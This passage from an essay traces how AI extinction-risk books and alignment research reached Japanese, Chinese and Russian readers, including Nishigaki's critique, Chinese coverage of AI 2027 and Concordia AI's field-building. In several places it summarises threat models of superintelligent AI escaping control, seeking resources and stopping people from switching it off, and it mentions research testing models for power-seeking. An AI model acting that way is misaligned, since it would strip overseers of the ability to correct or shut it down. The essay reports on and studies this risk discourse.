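The title presented Kurzweil's forecast as a deadline. Readers knew the phrasing from the "year 2000 problem", the fear that computers would fail when their clocks reached 2000. Masayuki Hiroguchi, a consultant at Ricoh Japan, compared the two in an article for the Japan Network Security Association. Hiroguchi wrote that 2000 had passed as if nothing had happened, but that the impact of 2045 would be incomparably larger. The article credits its illustration of accelerating progress to a web page that explains why the singularity won't be coming any time soon.

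Matsuda was worried too, though largely about resources running out. In a paper of the same name for the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, Matsuda (2014) argued that human prosperity rests on fossil fuels and minerals that will run short within decades. In the last chapter of the book, Matsuda starts from *The Limits to Growth*, the Club of Rome's 1972 report on resource exhaustion, and asks whether computers can save humanity. Bostrom fears that AI will end a civilisation that might otherwise last a very long time. But if civilisation is already heading for collapse and AI might prevent it, stopping AI looks reckless.

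The book also covers many threats. Matsuda discusses *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, the military use of AI, and, in a separate chapter, a coming age of mass unemployment that reaches securities traders and lawyers. Extinction by machines is one of many possibilities the book considers.

### Wonder and threat

In January 2015 the magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan, a professional body for computer scientists, devoted its New Year special to whether the singularity was 30 years away. In the introduction to *人類とICTの未来* (2015) ("The Future of Humanity and ICT"), Masahiko Tsukamoto writes that since childhood most people have imagined machines overtaking humans, but that they may have missed the next step, in which the machines take over scientific research and solve within a few years problems that had seemed hopeless. Tsukamoto considers this second step inevitable if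 the first is possible. I. J. Good made the same argument in 1965. The inference is too hasty, since a lot of research has to wait for experiments.

The title of Matsuda's article on the coming singularity puns on the 驚異 (wonder) and 脅威 (threat) of superintelligence, both pronounced *kyōi*. According to the abstract, the article covers the types of superintelligence, the projects under way, the dangers and the politics. The abstract does not mention Bostrom, whose book had come out in English five months earlier.

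The issue also advised companies to try to turn the harm from the singularity into business opportunities and secure a good position for themselves. It argued that there was no point in debating whether the singularity would come, because the United States and Europe were racing towards it. The harm it described was that society would need fewer engineers, doctors and teachers, and that companies and even states might not survive in their present form. It told readers not to bother thinking about the world after the singularity, because that world would be completely different. Anyone who follows this advice will never consider existential risk, since whether people survive is a question about what happens after the singularity.

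By the end of 2015, Kurzweil's date for the singularity, 2045, had spread well beyond computer science. *The Grand Hypothesis of "Singularity"* (2015), published in the advertising group Dentsu's magazine Dentsu-ho, asked how many people would have reacted to the number 2045 just two years earlier, and described a recent boom. A month before, the policy think tank NIRA had cited the date in a paper under the heading "The threat of artificial intelligence". The paper described a near future that makes one shudder and told companies, public authorities and individuals to act as soon as possible. It was mainly about global competition in automated production, logistics and data analysis, so the threat was largely that Japan would fall behind. The paper shows what a think tank was telling officials, but it is weaker evidence of what officials believed.

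The popular books left open whether the singularity would turn out well or badly. Yoji Kozaki's *シンギュラリティ* (2018) ("Singularity"), an illustrated introduction, asks in its first chapter whether paradise or ruin lies beyond the singularity, then moves on to game-playing programs and humanoid robots. The Japanese academic library catalogue lists copies at 219 libraries.

Fear was therefore common during the boom, but people mostly feared losing a job or a market. Retraining and investment are sensible remedies for those losses, but they do nothing about a machine that nobody can control.

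### The warnings arrive

The order of translation only partly explains why existential risk came second. Japanese readers had had Matsuda's book for almost five years when Nikkei published Bostrom's. But a blunt warning was already on sale during the boom. In 2015 the business publisher Diamond issued Barrat's book under a title that means "Artificial Intelligence: Humanity's Worst and Last Invention", which is harsher than the English one.

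A fixed date probably helped as well. Journalists can write about 2045, and a company can put it in a plan. The warnings about superintelligence mostly avoided dates. Russell once told a World Economic Forum meeting that superintelligence might arrive within his children's lifetime, and stressed that this was strictly off the record. *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?* (Dihal, 2020) recounts that an article about his remark appeared less than two hours later. Bostrom's foreword does not claim that a breakthrough is near. A Japanese reader who came to find 2045 silly still had no reason to dismiss Bostrom or Russell, but may well have lumped them together with Kurzweil.

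Japanese reviews of Bostrom, Barrat, Tegmark and Russell are poorly documented, and none is known from a national newspaper. Reviewers abroad classified Bostrom differently from the Japanese library that put him under artificial intelligence. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), for example, lists "existential risk" as its first keyword. The most detailed Japanese objections come from philosophers and scholars who wrote their own books, often with Kurzweil in mind.

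### Nishigaki's case against the singularity

Toru Nishigaki, a scholar of information, published *AI原論* ("Principles of AI") with Kodansha in 2018. Its subtitle means "the rule of God and human freedom". In *Nishigaki, Toru, AI Genron*, Katsuya Yamamoto summarised the book's argument chapter by chapter and mostly agreed with it.

Nishigaki starts by asking whether AI is supposed to aim for practical knowledge that helps living things survive or absolute truth that holds for everyone. He thinks AI researchers have confused the two because they share the ordinary belief that an objective world exists and that we simply take part in it. Philosophers since Kant have attacked that belief.

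Nishigaki then distinguishes machines from living things. A machine follows rules that somebody else gave it, and an observer can in principle inspect them. A living thing changes its own rules to suit its surroundings, and an outside observer cannot work out how the way it makes those changes will itself change. He calls only living things autonomous. An AI that runs on a program cannot be autonomous in this sense, so he concludes that it will never have a mind like ours or surpass human intelligence.

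This may be a good argument against conscious robots, but Russell's warning does not depend on them. Russell counts a machine as intelligent if its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives, whether or not it feels anything. He warns of a machine that very competently pursues a wrong objective people have given it. Because its objective comes from outside, such a machine lacks autonomy in Nishigaki's sense. Yudkowsky and Soares would also dispute that an observer can inspect the rules. They argue that engineers grow a modern AI through training and cannot tell what it will do by examining the result. Nishigaki concedes that prediction may be difficult in practice, and safety depends on whether prediction works in practice.

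Some of Nishigaki's examples are out of date. In 2012 a Google system learned to pick out cats from YouTube videos, and admirers said it had acquired the concept of a cat. Nishigaki replied that it had only sorted patterns. He pointed out that supermarket shoppers distinguish *hamachi* (farmed yellowtail) from *buri* (wild yellowtail), which they could not do by appearance alone. That was a fair criticism of an image classifier. A current chatbot can explain the difference, so the example no longer shows a limit on what machines can do, although Nishigaki could still deny that the chatbot understands it.

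A more abstract version of the point, which draws on the French philosopher Quentin Meillassoux, is that machines calculate probabilities over a set of outcomes that already exists, whereas living things can face an unprecedented situation and create something new. Machines have since solved problems that no person had solved, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they can only process the past.

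Nishigaki also finds a contradiction in Kurzweil. The singularity is meant to bring knowledge beyond anything human, yet Kurzweil expects to get there by copying the human brain, which is imperfect. A copy of something imperfect probably wouldn't lead to absolute knowledge, but Bostrom's superintelligence only has to be much better than people at nearly everything. A perfect copy of a good engineer that ran a thousand times faster would already be a serious competitor, and copying the brain is only one of the routes Bostrom considers.

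### Salvation by machine

The book takes its subtitle from its discussion of religion. Nishigaki asks why Americans and Europeans so readily accept transhumanism (the hope of overcoming human limits through technology), and traces their acceptance to Christianity and its Jewish roots. He identifies three inherited ideas: a creator who designed the universe, a rational order within it, and a chosen few who can understand that order. In the modern version, the chosen few are rich people who work in technology.

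Some of this has independent support. Geraci, a scholar of religion, found that popular Western books on robotics and AI use Jewish and Christian themes of salvation, even though nearly all their writers reject the God of those religions. The books he studied promise immortality by uploading the mind into a machine, which fits Kurzweil well. Nishigaki's other evidence is weaker. He points out that many leading computer scientists, including Kurzweil and Google's founders, have Jewish ancestry, but we can't infer their beliefs from that.

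Tracing the fear of superintelligence to religious ideas, however thoroughly, would not settle whether the fear is justified. Christians expected the world to end long before physicists worked out that the sun will one day make the earth uninhabitable, and that earlier belief does not make the physicists wrong. If the fear of superintelligence resembles a religious belief, that is a reason to check the argument carefully.

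Nishigaki's political worry holds up much better. He warns that the people who operate an AI can secretly manipulate it while the public treats it as an oracle, which he calls a skilful "religious rule" for the 21st century. Human and machine decisions become so entangled that nobody can say who made a mistake, and the operators escape responsibility. Yamamoto adds that this could already happen with credit scores and predictions of reoffending. Nishigaki wants engineers to instead build "intelligence amplifiers" that strengthen human abilities.

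Nishigaki's argument resembles Mühlhoff's in Germany, which also holds that the danger comes from the people who own the machines. But Nishigaki made his in 2018 and was mainly attacking a fantasy of salvation, so he had less need to accuse anyone of distracting the public with extinction. His argument is compatible with Bostrom's, since an operator might first use an AI as an oracle to control other people and later lose control of it.

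In 2026 Nishigaki returned to the subject with a book on generative AI. Miyamoto's *生成AIは、われわれに幸福をもたらすのか？* ("Will Generative AI Bring Us Happiness?") presented it on Kodansha's site in June. The publisher describes the book as showing a "third way" between simply affirming AI and rejecting it, and says that the spread of chatbots can no longer be reversed. Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop the development of more capable systems, but could accept that today's chatbots will remain.

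### Neither master nor slave

The Kyoto philosopher Yasuo Deguchi rejects the usual choice between AI as master and AI as slave. On Kyoto University's page about one of his books, the question is instead how people and AI could become best friends.

Deguchi gave this a more technical basis in a lecture in April 2026. In *AI時代に人間は不要か？* ("Are Humans Unnecessary in the Age of AI?"), Deguchi (2026) draws on the history of measuring the speed of light. From the late 19th century, physicists measured it by both optical and electromagnetic methods, and the results regularly differed by more than chance would explain. They concluded that every method has a systematic error. They assumed that results from different methods scatter around the true value, so combining them gives a closer estimate. Deguchi applies this reasoning to thinking, arguing that human and artificial intelligence each have biases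 that the other can expose and correct.

He expects the biases to differ because he considers an AI a "probability machine". He says its individual outputs are uncertain but their long-run frequencies are fixed in advance, whereas with a human brain even the frequencies are settled only afterwards.

In the physics, errors cancel when they are independent of one another, and the proposal depends on the same condition. But AI systems learn from human writing and pick up many human biases from it, so humans and AI may often be wrong in the same direction. Friendship is also a better answer to Kurzweil's critics than to Bostrom. A second opinion from a human would not correct a system whose goal is incompatible with human survival, because such a goal is not a measurement error. The friendship Deguchi hopes for therefore requires solving the alignment problem first.

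### Extinction reaches the bookshops

In 2026 Japanese publishers were selling books about extinction by AI to the general public. Hayakawa, a Tokyo publisher known for science fiction, released Yudkowsky and Soares's book as *超知能AIをつくれば人類は絶滅する* ("If We Build Superintelligent AI, Humanity Will Go Extinct"). The translation was out by October 2026, at most about 13 months after the original, compared with 40 months for Bostrom's book.

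Soon afterwards, on 10 September, Kodansha's site carried Aki Nakano's review of a rival book, with a headline saying that superintelligence will not destroy humanity. The blurb denies that "超知能AIで人類は絶滅する" ("humanity will go extinct through superintelligent AI") and says the time has come to redesign civilisation. It promises a strategy for Japan and a principle by which people and AGI can live together.

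The blurb doesn't name Yudkowsky or Soares, but the sentence it puts in quotation marks is Hayakawa's title without the words for "if we build", which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Yudkowsky and Soares predict extinction only if someone builds a superintelligence, and they want nobody to build one. Without that condition, the title becomes a prediction of doom that a hopeful book can easily contradict. A proper reply would have to explain how people could build a superintelligence and survive, which the book's "principle" may be an attempt to do.

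Kodansha also promoted the opposing view. On 24 October an editor recommended a different book in *「AIで人類滅亡？ そんなバカな」と思っている人へ* (Kodansha, 2026), which is addressed to people who think extinction by AI is absurd. The editor opens with two events from the September news. The United Nations Human Rights Council heard a warning that the most advanced AI might threaten humanity's existence, and the next day a researcher at Anthropic resigned, saying the AI race leads to extinction. The neuroscientist Kenichiro Mogi and the engineer and politician Takahiro Anno endorsed the book, which explains AGI and the "ten years" that will decide humanity's future. The editor treats extinction as a serious possibility but relies on the news to support this, and does not mention Yudkowsky and Soares in the opening or the blurb.

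Soshisha also published a translation of a sceptical book in April, under a title that means "The Society That Overrates AI". In it, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, argue that companies sell many AI products that do not work. Eisaku Ide, an expert on public finance at Keio University, reviewed it for the Asahi Shimbun, a national daily, in *「AI過大評価社会」書評* (2026). Ide had begun using AI to look up basic data and found the convenience a little creepy. Ide thinks the book clearly answers whether an advanced AI might end up ruling people: AI has no power to decide its own future, and the morals and good sense of its users will decide it.

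As a reply to the extinction thesis, this assumes what it needs to show. Bostrom, Russell, and Yudkowsky and Soares all ask whether people would keep that power once machines were much more capable than humans. Ide names none of them and may not have had them in mind. The review is stronger on present harms, such as exploited workers and fraudulent products, and on companies that use regulation to keep competitors out. That last complaint could also apply to a treaty that let only a few firms continue.

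Four weeks later the philosopher of science Ryo Uehara, also writing in the Asahi Shimbun, noted the huge number of new AI books on everything from business uses to the risk of extinction. Uehara chose three, none of them about extinction. One compares AI to a mirror that can only reflect the past, another is about AI and art, and in the third a Japanese game developer draws on *Gundam*, *Ghost in the Shell* and Buddhism. Uehara called the choice between recovering our humanity and leaving it behind a typically Western concern, and wanted perspectives from outside it. That choice may be a Western concern, but the predictions of human extinction apply to Japan as well.

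### A reader who could not refute it

The best evidence of how the Japanese edition of Yudkowsky and Soares's book affected a reader comes from Kyohei Mizutani, a former Google technical consultant who now works for an AI start-up. Mizutani had thought that talk of extinction sounded like a conspiracy theory. In Nikkei BOOK Plus's *AIは本当に危険？* ("Is AI Really Dangerous?"), published on 3 December 2026, Mizutani describes the shock of reading the book and being unable to refute it directly.

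Mizutani began to read more widely and at the end of October posted a long summary on X, written mainly for his wife. It got more than 2.1 million impressions. Some younger readers replied that it had made them anxious about the future, and Mizutani found this painful. In the article, he tried to help them by recommending five books without stirring up fear or sounding too optimistic. He lists the Hayakawa edition first, as the one to read if you read only one. He adds that nobody has to finish all five, since several are thick or translated.

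An impression only means that a post appeared on a screen, and Mizutani suspects that a recent series of cyberattacks made people more receptive. The account is still unusually good evidence of reception, because it names the book, describes the reader's view before and after, and comes from someone who already knew the technology. But failing to refute an argument doesn't mean accepting it, and Mizutani does not say in the introduction that extinction is likely.

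These books reached readers in the traditional way, through publishers and bookshops, and a social network played a part at the end. Japan also has groups devoted to the subject, including EA Japan, the national effective altruism group, and the AI Alignment Network, an association that promotes alignment research in Japan. It is much harder to establish what these groups have translated than what Hayakawa or Nikkei published, and no list comparable to the Portuguese team's has come to light. Researchers who join such groups can often read the technical papers in English, so they may need translations less than the young people who wrote to Mizutani.

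## How did AI risk books and alignment research reach Chinese readers?

The best-documented Chinese readers of AI risk books are heads of laboratories, who recommended the books, cited them in their own papers and discussed them with the authors on stage. No Chinese-language review of Bostrom, Tegmark or Russell in a general newspaper has been found, so the wider public's reaction is hard to judge. After 2022, essays and research papers mattered more than books. Chinese technology media summarised the best-known essays within days and sometimes translated them, usually without the passages about China.

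### *Human Compatible* in Chinese

In October 2020 a LessWrong user asked why nobody had translated Russell's *Human Compatible* into Chinese, given how heavily China seemed ready to invest in AI. The user wondered whether the most influential people in the Chinese field all read English and so did not need a translation.

One respondent said that a Chinese publisher would first have to want the book, and suggested asking Viking, the American publisher, whether talks had already begun. A promise to buy a thousand copies and give them away might help. The respondent also thought that Penguin, which owns Viking, might be preparing a translation through its Chinese division. Penguin would have needed a Chinese partner, because only licensed Chinese houses may publish books in mainland China.

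Another reply passed on a warning from someone in EA Hong Kong that a bad translation could do serious damage. It also quoted Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, who argued against mass outreach in new languages because he feared that first impressions of an idea in a language would be hard to correct later (lock-in). But Todd advised anyone who did use written material to prefer books, academic articles and podcasts for a niche audience, so his argument hardly counts against a book by a Berkeley professor.

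A more pessimistic user thought the book would change nothing, because Chinese developers would give any AI their own values whatever they read. Someone replied that developers can't give an AI their values just by wanting to, and that this is the alignment problem. An army that understood this would see an unaligned AI as a new enemy, and would avoid building one for the same reason it avoids building a bridge that might fall down. This is a good argument for translating the book even for readers whose values one distrusts, since self-interest is enough reason for them to act on it.

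The people debating whether a Chinese translation of Russell's book was possible or wise hadn't heard that one was already out or about to be. Someone working on the Chinese edition at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's research group, replied that CITIC, a large state-owned publisher, had published it the month before. If that reply came promptly, Chinese readers waited about a year for the book.

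Two leaders of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence endorsed the edition in 2021, according to an analyst at Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that promotes AI safety. The academy is a state-backed laboratory that built some of China's first large language models. The endorsers were Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, and Zhang Hongjiang, the academy's chairman. Zhang also discussed the book and the safety of AGI with Russell at one of China's most prestigious AI conferences. Their support probably mattered more to researchers than a good newspaper review would have.

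Russell continued to reach Chinese audiences in person. In June 2023 he debated safety and alignment in Beijing with Andrew Yao (Yao Qizhi), a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Wallstreetcn's *"Turing Award winner" Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023) reports that Russell thought ChatGPT and GPT-4 were not really answering questions, because they did not understand the world, and that he was most worried about the apparently unconstrained competition among technology companies. *AI Expert Stuart Russell Urges AI 'Arms Race' End, Safety First* (Jin, 2025) reports that he raised this concern again in Shanghai two years later, saying developers should put safety ahead of the race to build ever more advanced black boxes.

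Two days before the debate with Yao, Tegmark spoke at Tsinghua University with the alignment researcher David Krueger. Tsinghua AIR's notice, *Max Tegmark & Professor David Krueger Discuss the Impact and Risks* (2023), introduces Tegmark as author of *Life 3.0*.

### What scientists and philosophers did with Bostrom

The strongest evidence that Chinese scientists used these books is an article by Liu, Zhang and colleagues. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2021) warns that humanity may face major risks once AGI arrives. Its seven authors include Huang and Gao Wen, who both belonged to a committee that advises the government on AI strategy. The article traces the danger to models nobody can interpret, algorithms and hardware that may fail, and a machine consciousness nobody can control. It proposes judging an AGI by its capabilities, motives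 and behaviour.

The article recommends "motivation selection", Bostrom's term for shaping a machine's goals instead of limiting what it can do. According to the Concordia analyst, the article bases its summary of possible approaches to alignment on *Superintelligence* and also cites *Life 3.0*.

*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a critical essay on three prominent researchers, says the article is not very good. The article uses "consciousness" to mean something like a human ability to learn in one place and a tendency to escape control in another. In what the critic calls a ramble about human values, it proposes evolutionary algorithms, moves on to reinforcement learning and agents that accumulate values, and then suddenly declares that only emulating a whole brain would work.

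A more charitable explanation is that the article condensed a chapter of *Superintelligence* into part of its seven pages. The chapter, on giving a machine values, treats evolution, reinforcement learning, the gradual accretion of values and brain emulation as separate options, each with its own difficulties. The article's material evidently came from Bostrom, but readers who knew only this version would have struggled to follow his argument.

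Huang may have become interested in the subject independently of Bostrom, and he soon had views of his own. In 2015 he wrote about a "superbrain" that could match or surpass the human brain. He hoped it would be less narrow-minded than people, but admitted that he might be too optimistic and that we might meet either angels or devils. He later signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. By 2025 he preferred to speed up defences, saying that one shouldn't blunt a spear for being too sharp but build a stronger shield. According to the same essay, his own academy has not been a major producer of safety research.

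Philosophers also took superintelligence seriously. *The Bostrom of China?* (Ding, 2018) presents a translated essay by Zhao Tingyang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Zhao treats superintelligence as an existential risk and sets out conditions for surviving it. People would need practically unlimited energy, so that they and the machines had no reason to compete for it. Engineers would need to build a kind of bomb into each AI that destroys it if it tries to change its own program. The world would also need a new politics, which Zhao bases on the old Chinese idea of *tianxia*, "all under heaven".

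The first two conditions would probably fail against the machine Bostrom describes. It would still seek other resources and have a reason to stop people from switching it off, however much energy there was. It could also leave its own program unchanged and write a second, better one. The political condition looks stronger, and the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares want would also require unusual agreement among states.

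From late 2017 the Berggruen Institute held workshops in which AI scientists and philosophers discussed human nature and machine ethics. The workshops led to a Chinese volume of more than 300 pages by Zhao and other Chinese thinkers. In one chapter, Zhao argues that the unlimited advance of technology may be a dangerous gamble. Zhao also endorsed a book on the risks of superintelligence by Yang Qingfeng of Fudan University in Shanghai. The university's AI governance centre, CGAIG, published the endorsement, in which Zhao warns that every proposed response may prove ineffective and hopes that time will wait for humanity. In July 2026 Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026) published a Chinese report on how risks change in the age of superintelligence.

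Chinese scholars also wrote their own books, as the organiser of the German translation project had recommended. Ni (2022), in *Humans and the evolution of algorithms*, compared the Chinese edition of *The Age of AI*, co-written by Henry Kissinger, with a book by Lin Dong of China's National Defense University, and argued that culture gives Americans and Chinese markedly different views of AI. Kissinger's book isn't much of a warning about extinction, but it shows how quickly a Chinese publisher can release a translation of a famous author's work. The English edition came out in November 2021 and the Chinese one before the end of the year.

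### Concordia AI's lectures

Books introduced Chinese researchers to AI risk but gave students little guidance on what to work on. Concordia AI (安远AI) tried to provide that guidance. In 2022 it completed what it called the first lecture series on AI alignment in China. Two of the speakers, Tegmark and Brian Christian, had written popular books about AI. The other four, Rohin Shah, Krueger, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, were technical researchers.

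Concordia translated some alignment texts into Chinese to publicise the lectures. No list of these translations or count of their readers has been found, so it is impossible to tell whether they did more than attract people to the lectures. The Portuguese volunteers had to find readers for each text after translating it, whereas people who had signed up for Concordia's lectures already had a reason to read.

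In the same year, a participant in an EA Forum discussion argued that translators should start with the AGI Safety Fundamentals course. Someone who starts with a general wish to do good has to come to like effective altruism, then decide that alignment matters, then want to work on it, before looking for a way to begin. A Chinese version of 80,000 Hours' advice might get people that far, but they would then find almost no structured way to learn the subject in Chinese. This is a strong reason to translate technical material first, though it is unclear whether anyone finished a Chinese version of the course.

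Chinese researchers soon began to write their own introductions. *AI Safety in China #4*, an issue of Concordia's newsletter from late 2023, reports on surveys of alignment and model evaluation. A good survey can replace a lot of translation because students can learn the main ideas of many papers from one text.

Commercial media handled much of the rest. According to *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024), by May 2024 several Chinese outlets would quickly translate and analyse any interview given by Russell, Sam Altman or Yoshua Bengio. Institutional reports also reach Chinese readers quickly. When the second International AI Safety Report appeared in February 2026, Liu and Yuan, two research assistants at Fudan, published a digest the same month, *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (2026).

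### Essays on WeChat and Zhihu

The best evidence on the general technology public comes from AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), a study of more than 60 mainland Chinese pieces about four American essays. All four essays predict superintelligence within a few years. *Situational Awareness* argues that the United States should stay ahead through an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states deter one another from building a superintelligence. *AI 2027*, mentioned earlier, is a scenario of a race between the United States and China. *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discusses the main risks of powerful AI and how to defend against them.

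| Essay | Chinese pieces found | Estimated readership | Pieces that mention US–China competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* (2024) | 13 | hundreds of thousands | not reported |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) | 6 | hundreds of thousands | not reported |
| *AI 2027* (2025) | more than 20 | more than 1 million | 60% |
| *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) | more than 20 | more than 1 million | 18% |

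Most pieces had between 1,000 and 100,000 views. The readership totals presumably add up these views, which would count a person twice if they opened two articles. Even so, the Portuguese site would have needed about 40 years to reach a million.

The study found the best articles on WeChat, the messaging app where most Chinese people also read news. Two AI accounts, AI Era and Synced, have millions of followers each, and mainstream sites regularly republish their articles. AI Era summarised Amodei's essay a day after it appeared and called him "gentle and elegant", even though he wants to keep advanced chips out of China. Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, had the liveliest discussions. One user compared humanity to passengers still discussing where to eat while the front of the car is already over the cliff. The threads on Amodei drew nearly 280,000 views.

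*Situational Awareness* attracted some readers because its author, Leopold Aschenbrenner, was making a lot of money with a hedge fund. His success brought it a second wave of coverage about a year after publication.

AI Frontiers describes the overall response as serious and sympathetic, based on 85% of 61 pieces being neutral, meaning they took no position on the essay. An editor may summarise a startling American forecast without comment because they believe it, or only because it attracts readers.

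*AI 2027* got a rougher reception from readers commenting online. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* covers the first four days after publication in April 2025 and describes a Zhihu thread with about 155,000 views and at least 36 replies. Some users called the scenario half science fiction and suspected that it was meant to influence American policy. Many objected to its portrayal of China's role. One thought it was full of anti-China feeling and asked why former OpenAI employees hated China when so many of the company's staff were Chinese immigrants. Others discussed alignment, and one took the forecast more seriously because its lead author had been right before.

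Full translations hardly mattered at first. The same analysis found only one full translation of *AI 2027*, apparently made by Google's Gemini 2.5, and it had 105 views. People on Zhihu seem to have read the English original or summaries. The summaries were sometimes based on each other, since several gave the same wrong length for the report, 76 pages instead of 71.

### What editors leave out

Chinese versions of AI risk writings differ from the originals mostly in passages about China. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial news provider, published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay but cut the paragraph that names the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. A recruitment firm's translation kept the idea but replaced the party's name with "large state entities". AI Era's article on *AI 2027*, which also appeared on the news sites Sina Finance and The Paper, removed every Chinese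 element from the timeline.

This is a small loss for some arguments. The claim that a badly trained AI could escape control does not depend on which country trains it, and the cut translation kept Amodei's general discussion of how authoritarians could misuse AI. *AI 2027* loses more because, in its scenario, fear of the other country leads both sides to cut back on safety despite seeing signs of misalignment. A reader who never learns about the race has no obvious way to understand why the company continues when it sees the danger.

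The cuts probably come more from caution among writers and editors than from official orders. The original essays can be read in mainland China without special software, including *AI 2027* with its scenes of a coup against the party, and a censor would presumably block the source. Some omissions may also reflect taste. AI Frontiers points out that geopolitics may bore readers interested in new technology, which would also explain why an essay about deterrence got only six articles. One video uploader kept 46 minutes of a three-hour interview with two *AI 2027* authors and dropped the parts about both China and misalignment, though fear of the authorities doesn't explain the misalignment cut very well.

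Small publications can include more sensitive material than large ones. A post that retold *AI 2027* as "a science fiction article" kept the theft of AI models and even the references to Taiwan, and it had 24 views after two weeks. The blogger Liu Wei discussed Chinese espionage and called China by a nickname meaning roughly "Big East". Liu's site ran on WordPress, an international blogging service that the authorities frequently block, so Liu may live abroad. Anyone running a website from inside China must register it with the government. Officials apparently tolerate sensitive material more when few people read it, so an author who wants a large audience has a reason to cut such material before publishing.

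China's rules on foreign non-profits affect who can pay for translations. Since 2017 a foreign non-profit has had to register with the police, or file plans for a temporary activity, before operating in mainland China. People there may not take money for such work from a non-profit that has done neither. A Western foundation therefore can't simply pay a student in Beijing to translate the Sequences, which Open Philanthropy's call invited bilingual people elsewhere to do. There is no recorded case of this law stopping a translation of AI risk writing, but it favours Chinese companies and organisations, which have to consider what the authorities will accept.

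### Did any of it take root?

In 2023 a LessWrong user with inside knowledge of the Chinese technology industry wrote that the Chinese forums on effective altruism, rationality and AI safety consisted mostly of expatriates or people outside China. Most posts were in English and repeated or translated Western ideas. According to the user, the only significant safety organisation was Concordia (安远), which was only trying to build a field, and only one group in China did technical alignment work, with its founder paying for everything personally. Enthusiasts had been trying to build a field for more than five years, but the user still couldn't see one.

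A commenter objected that the post contained almost no evidence and cited no Chinese newspapers. The objection was fair, but the counterexamples were also anecdotes. One person's interview about AI safety with a Chinese magazine got more than 100,000 views on WeChat and only positive comments. Another person co-wrote an article on existential risk for a Chinese academic newspaper, which had approached the co-authors after they wrote for *Time*. Even this commenter thought the idea was still mostly unknown in China.

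In the replies, the original poster wrote that AI safety did not strike people in China as strange, but that they talked and thought about it briefly and then forgot it. Colleagues said they would consider moving to a company that worked on the problem if it paid well, then shrugged and went back to work. If that is right, more translations would have achieved little, because people already understood the idea but had no job in which to pursue it.

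Nobody has counted the members of those forums, so the claim about expatriates remains one person's impression. The claim about technical work is easier to check. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted papers on the safety of the most advanced models that had a substantial contribution from Chinese authors. It found about six a month from spring to autumn 2023 and nearly 15 a month over the next six months, more than 120 in all. It also identified 11 key research groups, most of them in universities in Beijing and Shanghai. A group qualified if one of its researchers was among the last two or three authors, who usually guide the work, on at least three of the papers.

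The post's "one group" and Concordia's count cover different kinds of research, so the second doesn't refute the first. The group in the post, which later introduced itself in the comments, uses mathematical logic to study what happens to a machine's goal when the machine's picture of the world changes so much that the goal no longer refers to anything. LessWrong was built on foundational questions like this. Concordia's count includes watermarks for generated text, deepfake detection and defences against people who trick chatbots into breaking their rules. This work is all useful, and much of it doesn't depend on concern about extinction.

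Some of the work, however, is closer to the concerns in the books. Alignment was the largest category. A test from Tianjin University checks language models for power-seeking and self-awareness, and researchers at Peking University made early attempts to supervise systems stronger than the supervisor. Some of the work was also original. A test from the Shanghai AI Laboratory checks for specifically Chinese values such as harmony, and the Tianjin group studied whether a model's values carry over from one language to another.

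Concordia promotes this field, so it has a reason to report a lot of research in it. It also judged quality partly by whether the leading researchers had won prizes or been cited often, which reflects their past work more than the quality of these papers. The critic of the 2021 article found the recent work uneven too. The Shanghai laboratory has produced some of the country's best tests of dangerous capabilities. But its plan for trustworthy AGI presents research goals as methods engineers can already apply, and its "safe by design" model was trained in a fairly ordinary way.

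Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, an account of an American podcaster's visit, cites a Concordia database in which Chinese output rises from a couple of safety papers a month in 2023 to between 50 and 60 by mid-2026. The starting figure is lower than the one Concordia gave in 2024, perhaps because the criteria changed. With either figure, the 2023 post describes the field just before it grew rapidly. Papers on AI of every kind also multiplied in those years, so safety's share of the total may have grown much less.

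Little can be learned about translation from these papers, because the researchers, like those in Japan, can usually read English. In the presentations described in that account, the presenters credited prior work by METR, Redwood Research and other Western safety groups. Translated books and essays probably mattered more to people who do not write papers, including officials.

Chinese officials have adopted some of the language of AI risk. In January 2024 Premier Li Qiang spoke at Davos about red lines that AI must not cross. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI but gave it medium-to-low priority, because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term. In September 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, the country's AI regulator drew attention to loss of control. None of this can be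 traced to a particular book, and the China Media Project warns that Chinese officials may not mean the same thing by "AI safety" as Western researchers do. The Chinese term also covers security, and Chinese industry bodies have mostly worked on controlling content and data.

Chinese readers still mostly follow American work on AI safety more closely than Americans follow Chinese work. Cognitive Revolution reports that a large Chinese technology company runs an AI agent that reads American writing on AI safety every day and reports on it. No American outlet covered the opening of a safety institute at China's leading university.

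## What did the Russian-language rationalist community translate?

Russian readers probably had translated essays by Yudkowsky and Bostrom about six years before *Superintelligence* came out in English. Alexey Turchin, a member of the Russian Transhumanist Movement who had studied physics and art history at Moscow State University, translated them.

### Turchin's early translations

The Lifeboat Foundation, an American non-profit concerned with threats to human survival, credits Turchin with all the Russian translations on its website. Its *Advisory Board* page names five. Two are essays by Yudkowsky, one on AI as a factor in global risk and one on the biases that distort people's judgement of such risks. Two are by Bostrom: an analysis of how humanity could die out, and a primer on the doomsday argument, which tries to infer from our place in history how long humanity will last. The fifth,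 by Bostrom and Tegmark, is about how unlikely a doomsday catastrophe is. Only one of the five is mainly about AI, so readers of these translations encountered AI as one danger among many, much as Matsuda's readers did in Japan.

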